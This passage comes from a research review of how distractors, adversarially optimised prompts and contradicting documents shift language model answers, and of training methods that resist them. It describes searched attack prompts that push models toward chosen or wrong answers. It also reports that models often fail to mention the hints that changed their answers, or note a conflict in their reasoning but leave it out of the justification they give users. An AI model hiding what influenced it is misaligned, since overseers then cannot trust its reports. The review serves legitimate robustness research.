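With reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved ten fewer of the 576 problems when irrelevant text was added. Qwen3.5-27B scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 on the clean problems but lost over five times as much accuracy, so high accuracy on clean problems doesn't guarantee robustness to irrelevant text.

To check whether length alone explained the losses, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler, the words "Unimportant Content", to problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B, the model with the largest loss from distractors, fell by only one point. The content of the distractor rules therefore seems to cause nearly all of the loss, at least in this model.

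Some answers also changed from wrong to right when distractors were added, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra rules can prompt deeper thinking. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of this, because they sampled only one answer per problem and left the models' usual randomness on.

Small models can do well when the distractors have nothing in common with the problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 openly available models a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B", where A and B were meaningless strings. They mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules about other strings. Nine models never fell below 95 percent accuracy. The worst result was 65 percent, for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with 64 irrelevant rules.

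But the correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would have scored 100 percent. The seven instruction-tuned models may have done this, because they also usually answered "True" in another part of the test, where the rules contradicted each other and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". They scored between 0 and 0.3 percent there. Without chains that have a missing link, where "True" is wrong, the benchmark can't show whether these models followed the right rules at all. Each setting also had only 20 trials, so even a score of 19 out of 20 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 76 to 99 percent.

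### Text that a search has chosen

Tests with ordinary distractors don't measure how much harm the worst possible text could do. In 2025, the CatAttack project ran an automated search for sentences that would make reasoning models fail at any math problem. One sentence it found, a remark that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Doubling a low error rate may lower accuracy by only a few points, but the same irrelevant sentence works on many problems.

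Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for unrelated text that raises scores and for unrelated text that lowers them. A language model wrote 24 candidate instructions about a persona, a ritual or a style of speaking. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tried the rest on practice questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they used one set of questions to choose the best instruction and tested it on another set.

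With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning unrelated prompts averaged 73.2 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for an ordinary request to think step by step and 68.0 for PromptWizard, a program that optimizes instructions for each task. With the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts were about as good as the best alternative.

Why they worked is less clear. The published comparison has no condition without a prompt, so it can't show how much an unrelated prompt helped compared with none. Some baseline scores also look too low. Asked to think step by step, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33 percent of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, although it solved 92 percent of the QMFOL problems. Part of the gain may therefore come from prompts that got the model to finish its answer in the required format. Results with gibberish prompts, which kept just enough English to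 specify the format, support this explanation. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, they raised Qwen3.5-27B to 55.2 percent, as high as the readable prompts did.

The search for harmful prompts depended more on meaning. Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts about being first to make models always choose option A, and prompts about misdirection to make them choose wrong answers. These prompts are related to the behaviour, though not to the question, so this resembles semantic priming. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A 99.7 percent of the time after a prompt of this kind, compared with 92.2 percent after a direct order and 56.7 percent after gibberish. The method mostly failed in this model when the goal was a type of number. The model gave a prime number in 66 percent of its answers after direct orders, but in only 15 percent after prompts unrelated to the question.

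A prompt that helps a model on one task can ruin its performance on another. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 solved 90 percent of GSM8K problems with the prompt found for GSM8K, but 14 percent with the prompt found for a medical multiple-choice test. Whether a prompt will help or harm is hard to predict from its wording.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues report that more reasoning makes models worse when distractors are present. In the nonsense experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers much more stable. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

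Lee and colleagues sorted their questions into five groups by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. This correlation across different pairs of questions and distractors doesn't show that the models would have done better with less reasoning, because a confusing distractor could cause both the errors and the extra reasoning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang kept the questions the same and changed the amount of reasoning, which is a much better test of cause and effect.

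Their distractor was nonsense, though, and reasoning about nonsense is unlikely to lead to any conclusion. The distractor rules in QMFOL, by contrast, look relevant. Adding 20 of them lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 21.5 points with reasoning switched off and by 2.6 points with it on. For GPT-5.4, the loss shrank from 13.4 points to 1.7. Reasoning therefore seems to help against plausible distractors too, at least in logic problems where the model can check each rule.

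There are exceptions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) did vary the length of reasoning, and found that the Claude models of the time became more distracted as they reasoned longer about simple counting questions. One puzzle says that someone has a cat and a dog, then adds irrelevant probabilities about the animals' weights. When the question is this easy, further reasoning mainly gives the model more chances to use the extra numbers. Lee and colleagues used the same puzzles to examine the internal workings of a small Qwen3 reasoning model, and found that it paid much more attention to the irrelevant text when its answer was wrong. That is also a correlation, but it is consistent with the model having used the extra numbers in its reasoning.

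### Training on examples

Telling a model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information requires no training, but it doesn't always work. On NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that a prompt designed to help models find evidence in long texts changed the harmonic means of two Qwen3 models by between −6 and +2 percent. Several methods that automatically rewrite the prompt or keep notes for the model did little better, and sometimes removed information the model needed.

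Researchers have therefore tried to train models to resist irrelevant text. Unlike masking attention heads, training doesn't require anyone to mark which part of the input is context.

The simplest approach is to train a model on solved problems that contain distractors. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) trained three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on word problems of this kind and compared them with the same models trained on problems without irrelevant numbers. In one problem, a shop has 600 bags of dog food weighing 50 kilograms and 327 bags of cat food, and the question is how many more bags of dog food there are. Each solution first explains which information is irrelevant, in this case the weight.

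The paper reports average gains of 8.2 points on simple problems with distractors and 7.1 on complex ones. The 8.2 average mixes two kinds of training, because the largest model's result comes from training on problems both with and without distractors, while the other models trained only on problems with distractors. When all the models trained only on problems with distractors, the average gain on simple problems was 7.1 points, and the largest model's score fell by 1.6 points. The simple test set had only about 60 problems, so 7 points is roughly four problems.

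Training examples seem to help most when they resemble the test. When Yang and colleagues trained models on GSM-DC problems with two to seven steps, performance dropped sharply on longer ones. After they included problems of up to 15 steps, training with many distractors gave the best results across different amounts of irrelevant text. They also had a second model score each partial solution so that the first could abandon bad lines of reasoning early, which improved results on unfamiliar problems by up to 6.3 percent.

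Lee and colleagues found that training on examples usually made models perform worse. They trained three reasoning models on a broad mixture of questions, with and without distractors, and then tested them on NoisyBench. The table shows the harmonic means with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1 (small Llama version) | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
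| Training on examples | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for right answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for right answers and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

They blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. That would explain the contrast with *Cutting Through the Noise*, where older models that were weak at arithmetic practised one narrow type of problem. The models tested on NoisyBench already had good reasoning skills that training could damage, and the test covered many tasks unlike the training examples.

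### Rewarding the use of evidence

Reinforcement learning worked better. The model writes its own answers, and an automatic judge rewards the good ones. A model rewarded only for its final answer can get it right without separating the evidence from the distractors, so Lee and colleagues added a second reward, called RARE. While it reasons, the model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information and put it between two markers. It earns the reward if this passage matches a reference text.

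Adding RARE to the answer reward raised the average for all three models and all three kinds of distractor. The gain was small for the largest model, whose average with random documents was 45.5 without training, 46.2 with the answer reward alone, and 47.6 with both rewards.

The paper's most impressive result, an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B trained with RARE and tested with random documents, is an error. It would be a 55 percent gain over the untrained model's 35.7, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which is a gain of 25 percent. Their arithmetic mean is 51.0, so using that instead doesn't explain the printed figure either. The corrected advantage of RARE over the reward for answers, 44.7 against 38.1, comes mostly from one dataset of reasoning puzzles, where the scores are 33.4 and 15.9. Without that dataset, the averages are 46.2 and 44.4.

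In the main NoisyBench results, what appears to be the same Qwen3-4B model scored 45.2 with random documents before any training. The trained model scored about the same, at 44.7. RARE consistently beat the simpler reward, which is reasonable evidence that rewarding the use of evidence helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Letting a model distract itself

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as a model learns to resist them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, solve this by having the model write its own. A single model plays two roles. As the reasoner, it answers a mathematics problem several times, which gives its normal success rate. As the adversary, it then writes plausible but misleading hints for the same problem. Finally it answers the problem again with each hint in the prompt. The adversary's reward is the damage done by the hint:

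reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If the model solves a problem 80 percent of the time alone and 30 percent of the time with the adversary's hint, the adversary's reward is 0.5. If the model solves the problem only 10 percent of the time alone, the reward can't exceed 0.1. The adversary therefore gains most by attacking problems that the model can usually solve. The model is rewarded for right answers both with and without hints, so it keeps practising ordinary problems.

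This training raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.2 to 10.2 points in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The benchmarks test general mathematical performance, so these gains can't be compared with a reduction in the harm from distractors. They suggest that a model can learn to resist misleading hints without getting worse at ordinary problems.

The trained adversary is also useful for testing other models. Hints from the 4-billion-parameter version lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. This drop is larger than the one 20 distractor rules caused for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in QMFOL, although the tasks differ. Strong models can therefore resist irrelevant rules and still be vulnerable to text from a model trained to mislead.

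### Stable predictions from the start

All these methods start with a finished model. Ordinary pretraining gives a model no signal about when to ignore distant text. *Learning When Not to Listen* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds such a signal with a method called SPAR.

One training method divides each text into a distant part and a recent part, and makes a second copy with chunks of the distant part shuffled. The model predicts the words of the recent part in both copies. For some words, its two predictions should be nearly the same. For example, "Lumpur" is very likely after "Kuala", whatever came a thousand words earlier. For other words, such as the name of a character introduced on the first page, the distant text is essential.

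SPAR separates these cases with two conditions. The recent text alone must give the right word a high enough probability, and the full text must not add much:

P(word | recent text) ≥ first threshold

log P(word | full text) − log P(word | recent text) ≤ second threshold

A word whose probability rises from 0.80 to 0.84 with the full text would probably qualify, while one that rises from 0.05 to 0.90 would not. For the words that qualify, training penalizes any difference between the predictions in the two copies:

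total loss = ordinary prediction loss + λ × average difference between the two predictions

The weight λ sets how much this stability counts. For all other words, the model learns as usual and can still use distant evidence.

Zhu, He and colleagues continued the training of five existing models with this method, SPAR, and compared them with copies that received ordinary training using the same amount of compute. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.4 points. The score of the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 78.4 to 80.1. They also trained three small models from scratch. SPAR raised these models' average scores on ten general benchmarks, but the gain shrank as the models grew, from 3.1 points at 0.3 billion parameters to 0.9 at 1 billion.

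The gains on RULER are small but cover five models, with results averaged over three training runs per model. They apply to long documents that contain both useful and useless parts, and shuffled chunks are a mild disturbance compared with a hard negative or a false hint. SPAR also does not teach the model to ignore anything in the recent part of the text, which is where a misleading word right before a question would fall.

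## What does a changed answer show about what a model knows?

When an inserted word changes a model's answer, the change alone doesn't show why. At least four explanations fit the case in which BERT completes "Birds can ___" with "fly" and then, after "Talk?", with "talk":

1. BERT never knew that birds can fly, and only matched the sentence to similar text from its training.
2. BERT knows the fact, but "Talk?" pushed another candidate above it.
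3. BERT reasonably treated "Talk?" as evidence about the missing word, because what comes before a sentence usually bears on it.
4. BERT was unsure from the start, and a small push was enough to change its first choice.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix may differ between questions, but they make different predictions. If the model never had the fact, it can't recover it once the distractor stops interfering. If the model weighs evidence well, text that contains no evidence shouldn't change its answer. If uncertainty is the cause, the changes should be largest on questions where the model was already uncertain.

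### Did the model ever know the fact?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had mostly matched patterns rather than learned facts. Their best evidence comes from an experiment on negation, in which they trained a BERT model from scratch on sentences about 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". Groups of subjects shared the same properties, so the model could in principle infer "x is not bad" from "x is good". For 30 percent of the subjects, they trained it on only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, then tested it on the others. It scored 90 percent on sentences it had seen and 20 percent on those it hadn't. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly.

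This is good evidence that BERT can store sentences without drawing simple conclusions from them, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks a fact whenever a misprime changes its answer.

Repairs inside a model test more directly whether it still knows the answer when distractors make it respond incorrectly. Kukreja and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by copying in the model's state from a run without distractors, but that state may already contain the answer. Masking about ten attention heads copies nothing from another run, and it still recovered 57 percent of the lost accuracy. Blocking a model's attention to a distractor can't give it an ability it lacks. However, the tasks were arithmetic problems and questions about supplied passages, so the result shows that the ability to work out an answer survives, which is not quite the same as a stored fact surviving.

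Help from related statements is better evidence about stored facts. In the Argentina example from Niu and colleagues, the statement about Russian that led Llama to "Spanish" doesn't contain that word, so Llama must have had the fact already but lacked a clear sign of what was being asked. A model can therefore know a fact and still answer wrongly, whether the question comes alone or after a distractor.

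A misprime changes a model's answer partly by strengthening a competing answer. "Fly" was still BERT's second choice after "Talk?", and when Niu and colleagues switched off the heads that promote words from the prompt, Llama's output moved back towards what it had been without the extra text. But Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence also weakens the support that the correct answer gets from the question.

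### How much evidence would justify the change?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives a way to test whether BERT's reaction to "Talk?" was reasonable. It is simplest in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

log [P(fly | prefix) / P(talk | prefix)] = log [P(fly) / P(talk)] + log [P(prefix | fly) / P(prefix | talk)]

All the probabilities are also conditional on the sentence "Birds can ___". The left side is how strongly a reader should favour "fly" over "talk" after seeing the prefix, and the first term on the right is how strongly the reader favoured it before. The last term, the evidence, compares how often this prefix would appear when the missing word is "fly" with how often it would appear when it is "talk". If the prefix is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the prefix should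 not change the reader's preference.

BERT's log probability for "fly" was 2.3 higher than for "talk" without the misprime "Talk?", and 2.3 lower with it. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about ten to one for "fly" to about ten to one for "talk", a shift by a factor of about 100. That shift would be justified only if "Talk?" were about 100 times more likely to appear when the missing word is "talk" than when it is "fly".

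The same calculation works for other examples in Kassner and Schütze's paper. Where a word was not among BERT's top three, the table gives a minimum or maximum.

| Question | Misprime | Lead of right answer before | Lead after | Shift | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___ | Kiev? | 0.4 | −6.1 | 6.5 | about 670 |
| Platonism is named after ___ | Cicero? | at least 4.3 | −1.2 | at least 5.5 | at least 240 |
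| Birds can ___ | Talk? | 2.3 | −2.3 | 4.6 | about 100 |
| A beagle is a type of ___ | Pigeon? | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | about 50 |
| Isaac's chains are made out of ___ | Iron? | 0.3 | at most −2.4 | at least 2.7 | at least 15 |
| Lexus is owned by ___ | Microsoft? | at least 1.0 | −1.4 | at least 2.4 | at least 11 |
| Quran is a ___ text | Secular? | at least 2.2 | 1.5 | at least 0.7 | at least 2 |

A factor of 100 in the birds example may be roughly right for a program that predicts text. A passage that opens with "Talk?" and continues "Birds can" is probably about talking, so "talk" is a sensible guess for the next word. Although parrots can both fly and talk, the formula still applies because only one word can fill the blank.

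A reader could also take the misprime as a suggested answer, as if someone had called it out in a quiz. How much weight the suggestion deserves depends on how reliable that person is. Suppose the person who offers "Kiev?" is right 90 percent of the time, and one in ten of their wrong guesses would be Kiev. The guess is then 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 90 times more likely if Kiev is right than if Moscow is. If the person is right only half the time, it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 10 times more likely.

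So a reader who trusted the guesser could justify a large shift, at least about an obscure birthplace. But nothing in the prompt suggests that the guesser is an expert, and the question mark suggests doubt. The defence is also much weaker for Platonism, because the question contains most of the answer, so a reader shouldn't need to weigh a stranger's guess. BERT's odds still moved by a factor of at least 240.

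Random words are harder to defend as evidence, since a word like "Promotion" is not a plausible answer to a question about the colour of a mango. In the averages that Niu and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of a single random word rose by 4.0 and that of the correct answer fell by 1.2, which shifted the odds between them by a factor of roughly 180. Some increase makes sense, because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again.

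Answer changes caused by pseudo-words are even harder to defend. A string like "grfogdm" suggests no answer, so the evidence term should be zero for every pair of candidates. Zhang and colleagues apply the same standard when they write that a desirable model would show little change under text without relevant evidence. Yet 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words changed many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were unrelated to those in another. If the models had treated the nonsense as evidence of something else, such as a careless user or a damaged file, they would probably have reacted in broadly similar ways.

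Zhang and colleagues also point out that copying can't be the whole cause, because the nonsense shares almost no words with the questions or answers. The nonsense is therefore unlikely to have changed the answers by making a competing answer more likely.

### Was the model just unsure?

Uncertain answers are easier to change because the same shift in log odds changes their probability more. If a text lowers the log odds of the right answer by 1, a model that gave this answer half the time will now give it 27 percent of the time, while a model that gave it 99 percent of the time will still give it 97 percent of the time.

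The nonsense experiment partly supports this explanation. A model's uncertainty was linked to the size of a change but not its direction, as one would expect if the added text had no meaningful content. The link also held on a log-odds scale, so it isn't only due to uncertain answers having more room to change. But the link was weak, so uncertainty is a useful warning sign but a poor predictor of how much the answer to any single question will change.

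Some of this uncertainty may come from the training data. If the training text contains contradictory versions of a fact, perhaps because the fact changed or people dispute it, the model's answers can be unstable even without a misleading prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), an overview of research on stored and supplied information, calls this intra-memory conflict.

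The kind of mistake the inserted text causes also matters. Zhang and colleagues took questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 percent and had a language model compare pairs of answers given with and without the inserted nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, 62 percent of the new errors were wrong calculations and only 7 percent were wrong facts. On SimpleQA, 96 percent were wrong facts. The nonsense mostly disrupted GPT-5.4's working on MMLU-Pro, so the changed answers there are weak evidence of what it knows. On SimpleQA, the model gave a different fact, but this comparison can't show whether it had found two stored answers almost equally likely or had been guessing.

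A model's uncertainty better explains which answers a misprime changes than how large the shifts are. An answer changes when the shift is larger than its lead. "Moscow" led "Kiev" by so little that any shift in the table above would have reversed the order. But most of the shifts were large, and "Plato" lost a lead of at least 4.3, or more than 70 to one. Kassner and Schütze selected these examples for publication, so the examples can't show how often each pattern occurs.

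### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished what someone knows from what they do on a given occasion. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky called the first competence and the second performance. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance but still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people should judge machine failures the way psychologists judge failures in infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at a supported one, which suggests that they expect it to fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers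 taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

In both cases, researchers removed a possible obstacle and tested again. Firestone, who writes mainly about image recognition, recommends putting machines under human limits, putting people under machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. A fair human version of the misprime test would need a time limit, which is an example of putting people under machine limits.

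Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids any claim that a model knows things as a person does. They argue that a failure does not always show a missing capacity, and list three other possible causes. The task may make an extra demand, the model may not have enough computation before it must answer, or another process inside the model may interfere.

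One example of interference comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network can learn a general method for these sums and still make errors, because answers it memorized earlier compete with the method until further training removes them. A distractor seems to interfere in a similar way, except that the competing material comes from the prompt.

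Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. The paper replies that if the distinction is made, the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words could count as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction helps when a model has trouble with the format of a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a base model that can't reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs, but may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings.

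The reply is less help with misprimes, because they changed BERT's probabilities themselves. Researchers still have to decide what text to give the model during the test, and that depends on which ability they want to measure. A fair test of whether a model has stored a fact leaves out stray words, because they can interfere with retrieving it. If researchers want to know whether the model can use the fact in a cluttered prompt, the stray words are part of the task, and a wrong answer is a real failure. The misprime results are therefore good evidence about BERT's ability to use facts when misleading words are present, but weak evidence about which facts it has stored.

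### When the text contradicts the model

Most of the inserted text so far has been irrelevant to the question. The sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" instead gives a false answer to it. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, or a context-memory conflict when they want to distinguish it from contradictions within the training data.

Irrelevant text should not change a model's answer. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the correct answer depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a report says about Germany's capital wants the report's answer, even if it is wrong, while someone who just asks for the capital wants Berlin. The document may also be right, because it can be newer than the model's training data.

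In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name and treated the new name as the correct answer. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues counted this as an error because the model had ignored its source, whereas Kassner and Schütze would have counted it as resisting a distraction.

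They used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and scored the results with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total of original and substitute answers. If a model gives the original answer 20 percent of the time, the substitute 50 percent, and something else 30 percent, the ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29 percent. It leaves out answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, which made up a large share in this study. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, while models trained on questions about news articles kept it up to 75 percent of the time. The ratio also rose with model size, across models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

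Models may keep their original answers partly because of the altered passages themselves. In a small check, people found the intended answer in 82 percent of passages altered this way and 91 percent of the originals. The models' training also mattered. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6 and 8.5 percent on two sets of questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

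### Measuring how far a text moves an answer

The memorization ratio counts only final answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the change in all of a model's answer probabilities. Their persuasion score for a context *c* before a question *q* is

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) × log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. A score of 0 means that the context changed nothing, and there is no fixed maximum. When "Talk?" comes before "Birds can ___", the score is about 1.8, calculated from BERT's figures for "fly", "talk" and all other answers combined. The susceptibility score of a question measures how easily text of any kind changes the answer. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by how likely each context is.

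Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of fact. They inserted statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", about the subject of the question or another subject. Statements about the question's subject were significantly more persuasive than those about another subject for at least 95 percent of the open questions and 83 percent of the yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Adding "Definitely" made statements more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. The models reacted differently to different text, which gives some support to the idea that they weigh it as evidence.

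They also compared real subjects with invented ones. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects were significantly less susceptible in 73 of the 122 open questions. This fits Bayes' rule, since a strong initial belief takes more evidence to overturn. But susceptibility was only weakly correlated with how often a subject and its answer had appeared together in the training data (rank correlation −0.23).

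A context could get a high persuasion score by making a model adopt its claim or by confusing the model completely, so the score doesn't show which answers became more likely. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves a model's answers towards a chosen target. For a false statement about Munich, the target would be a model that always answers "Munich".

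### How readily do recent models give way?

Recent chatbot models usually follow a false statement when nothing in the prompt casts doubt on it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five of them on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. One version put a single false sentence before the question. In another, the model first gave its own answer and was then told that a new source contradicted it. A third version, used for 100 of the questions, warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge.

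The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Right without the sentence | False sentence first | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | 73% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | 53% | 63% |

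The last column differs from the paper's totals, which range from 6 to 71 percent. Those totals appear to leave out replies that matched neither the false answer nor the model's own. The column counts every question, using the paper's separate rates for little-known, moderately known and well-known subjects. The difference implies that about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's matched neither answer. The instruction stopped these models from repeating the false claim, but it did not always bring back the answer they would have given without that claim.

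The models often didn't know the right answer, and in those cases it is reasonable to follow a document. But some models usually followed a false sentence even when they knew the answer. In a version that only reminded the model of its earlier answer within the same message, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98 percent of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, Claude on 93 percent, and Llama on 57 percent.

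A different instruction greatly reduced the models' use of the false sentence, so the second column of figures doesn't show that the sentence had erased what they knew, or that they had never known it. By default, they seem to respond as if a user who supplies a statement wants them to use it. Zhu, Li and Liu found something similar when they changed the label in front of a planted answer.

This deference doesn't look like careful weighing of evidence. If a model puts the odds that its answer is right at a thousand to one, it should switch to a document's claim only if the document is over a thousand times more likely to make that claim when it is true than when it is false. A model that applied this rule would resist much more on famous subjects than on obscure ones. When given only the false sentence, Claude followed it for 100 percent of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 99 percent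 of the most-viewed. The rates differed clearly only when Claude had already stated its own answer, and they were then 95 and 72 percent.

### Does a model admit what changed its answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could mention that an inserted text influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether it does by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

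A hint may have affected a model's answer even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. These models date from early 2025, and the rates are averages over several kinds of hint.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models point out when a document contradicts what they know. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. From 150 exam questions in health, economics and psychology, the researchers kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a realistic document supporting a wrong answer. The five models then answered the question with the document in the prompt and briefly justified their answers. The researchers also used two older sets of conflicting documents.

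On most of these sets, the models usually followed the false document even though they knew the right answers. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned one most often. The models were misled most by the psychology documents, which they also flagged least.

For every model, answers that flagged the conflict were much more likely to be right. The most common failure was to adopt the false answer without comment. Less often, and mainly in Gemini and Qwen, the model pointed out the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway. The second failure is more informative about what the model knows, because a model that notices the contradiction must still have some access to the fact. A model that doesn't mention the conflict may never have compared the document with what it knew, or may have compared them without reporting it.

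Models sometimes mention the conflict in their written reasoning but leave it out of the justification they give the user. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen noted it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, while Claude showed the opposite pattern. Commercial developers often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which could hide some of the remarks that Luo and colleagues were looking for. A model can also note a conflict without saying that the document changed its answer, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for hints.

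Luo and colleagues then gave the models practical tasks based on the same documents, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. They occasionally reported a conflict when the document supported the right answer, so a few of the warnings may have been false alarms or responses to other mistakes in the generated text.
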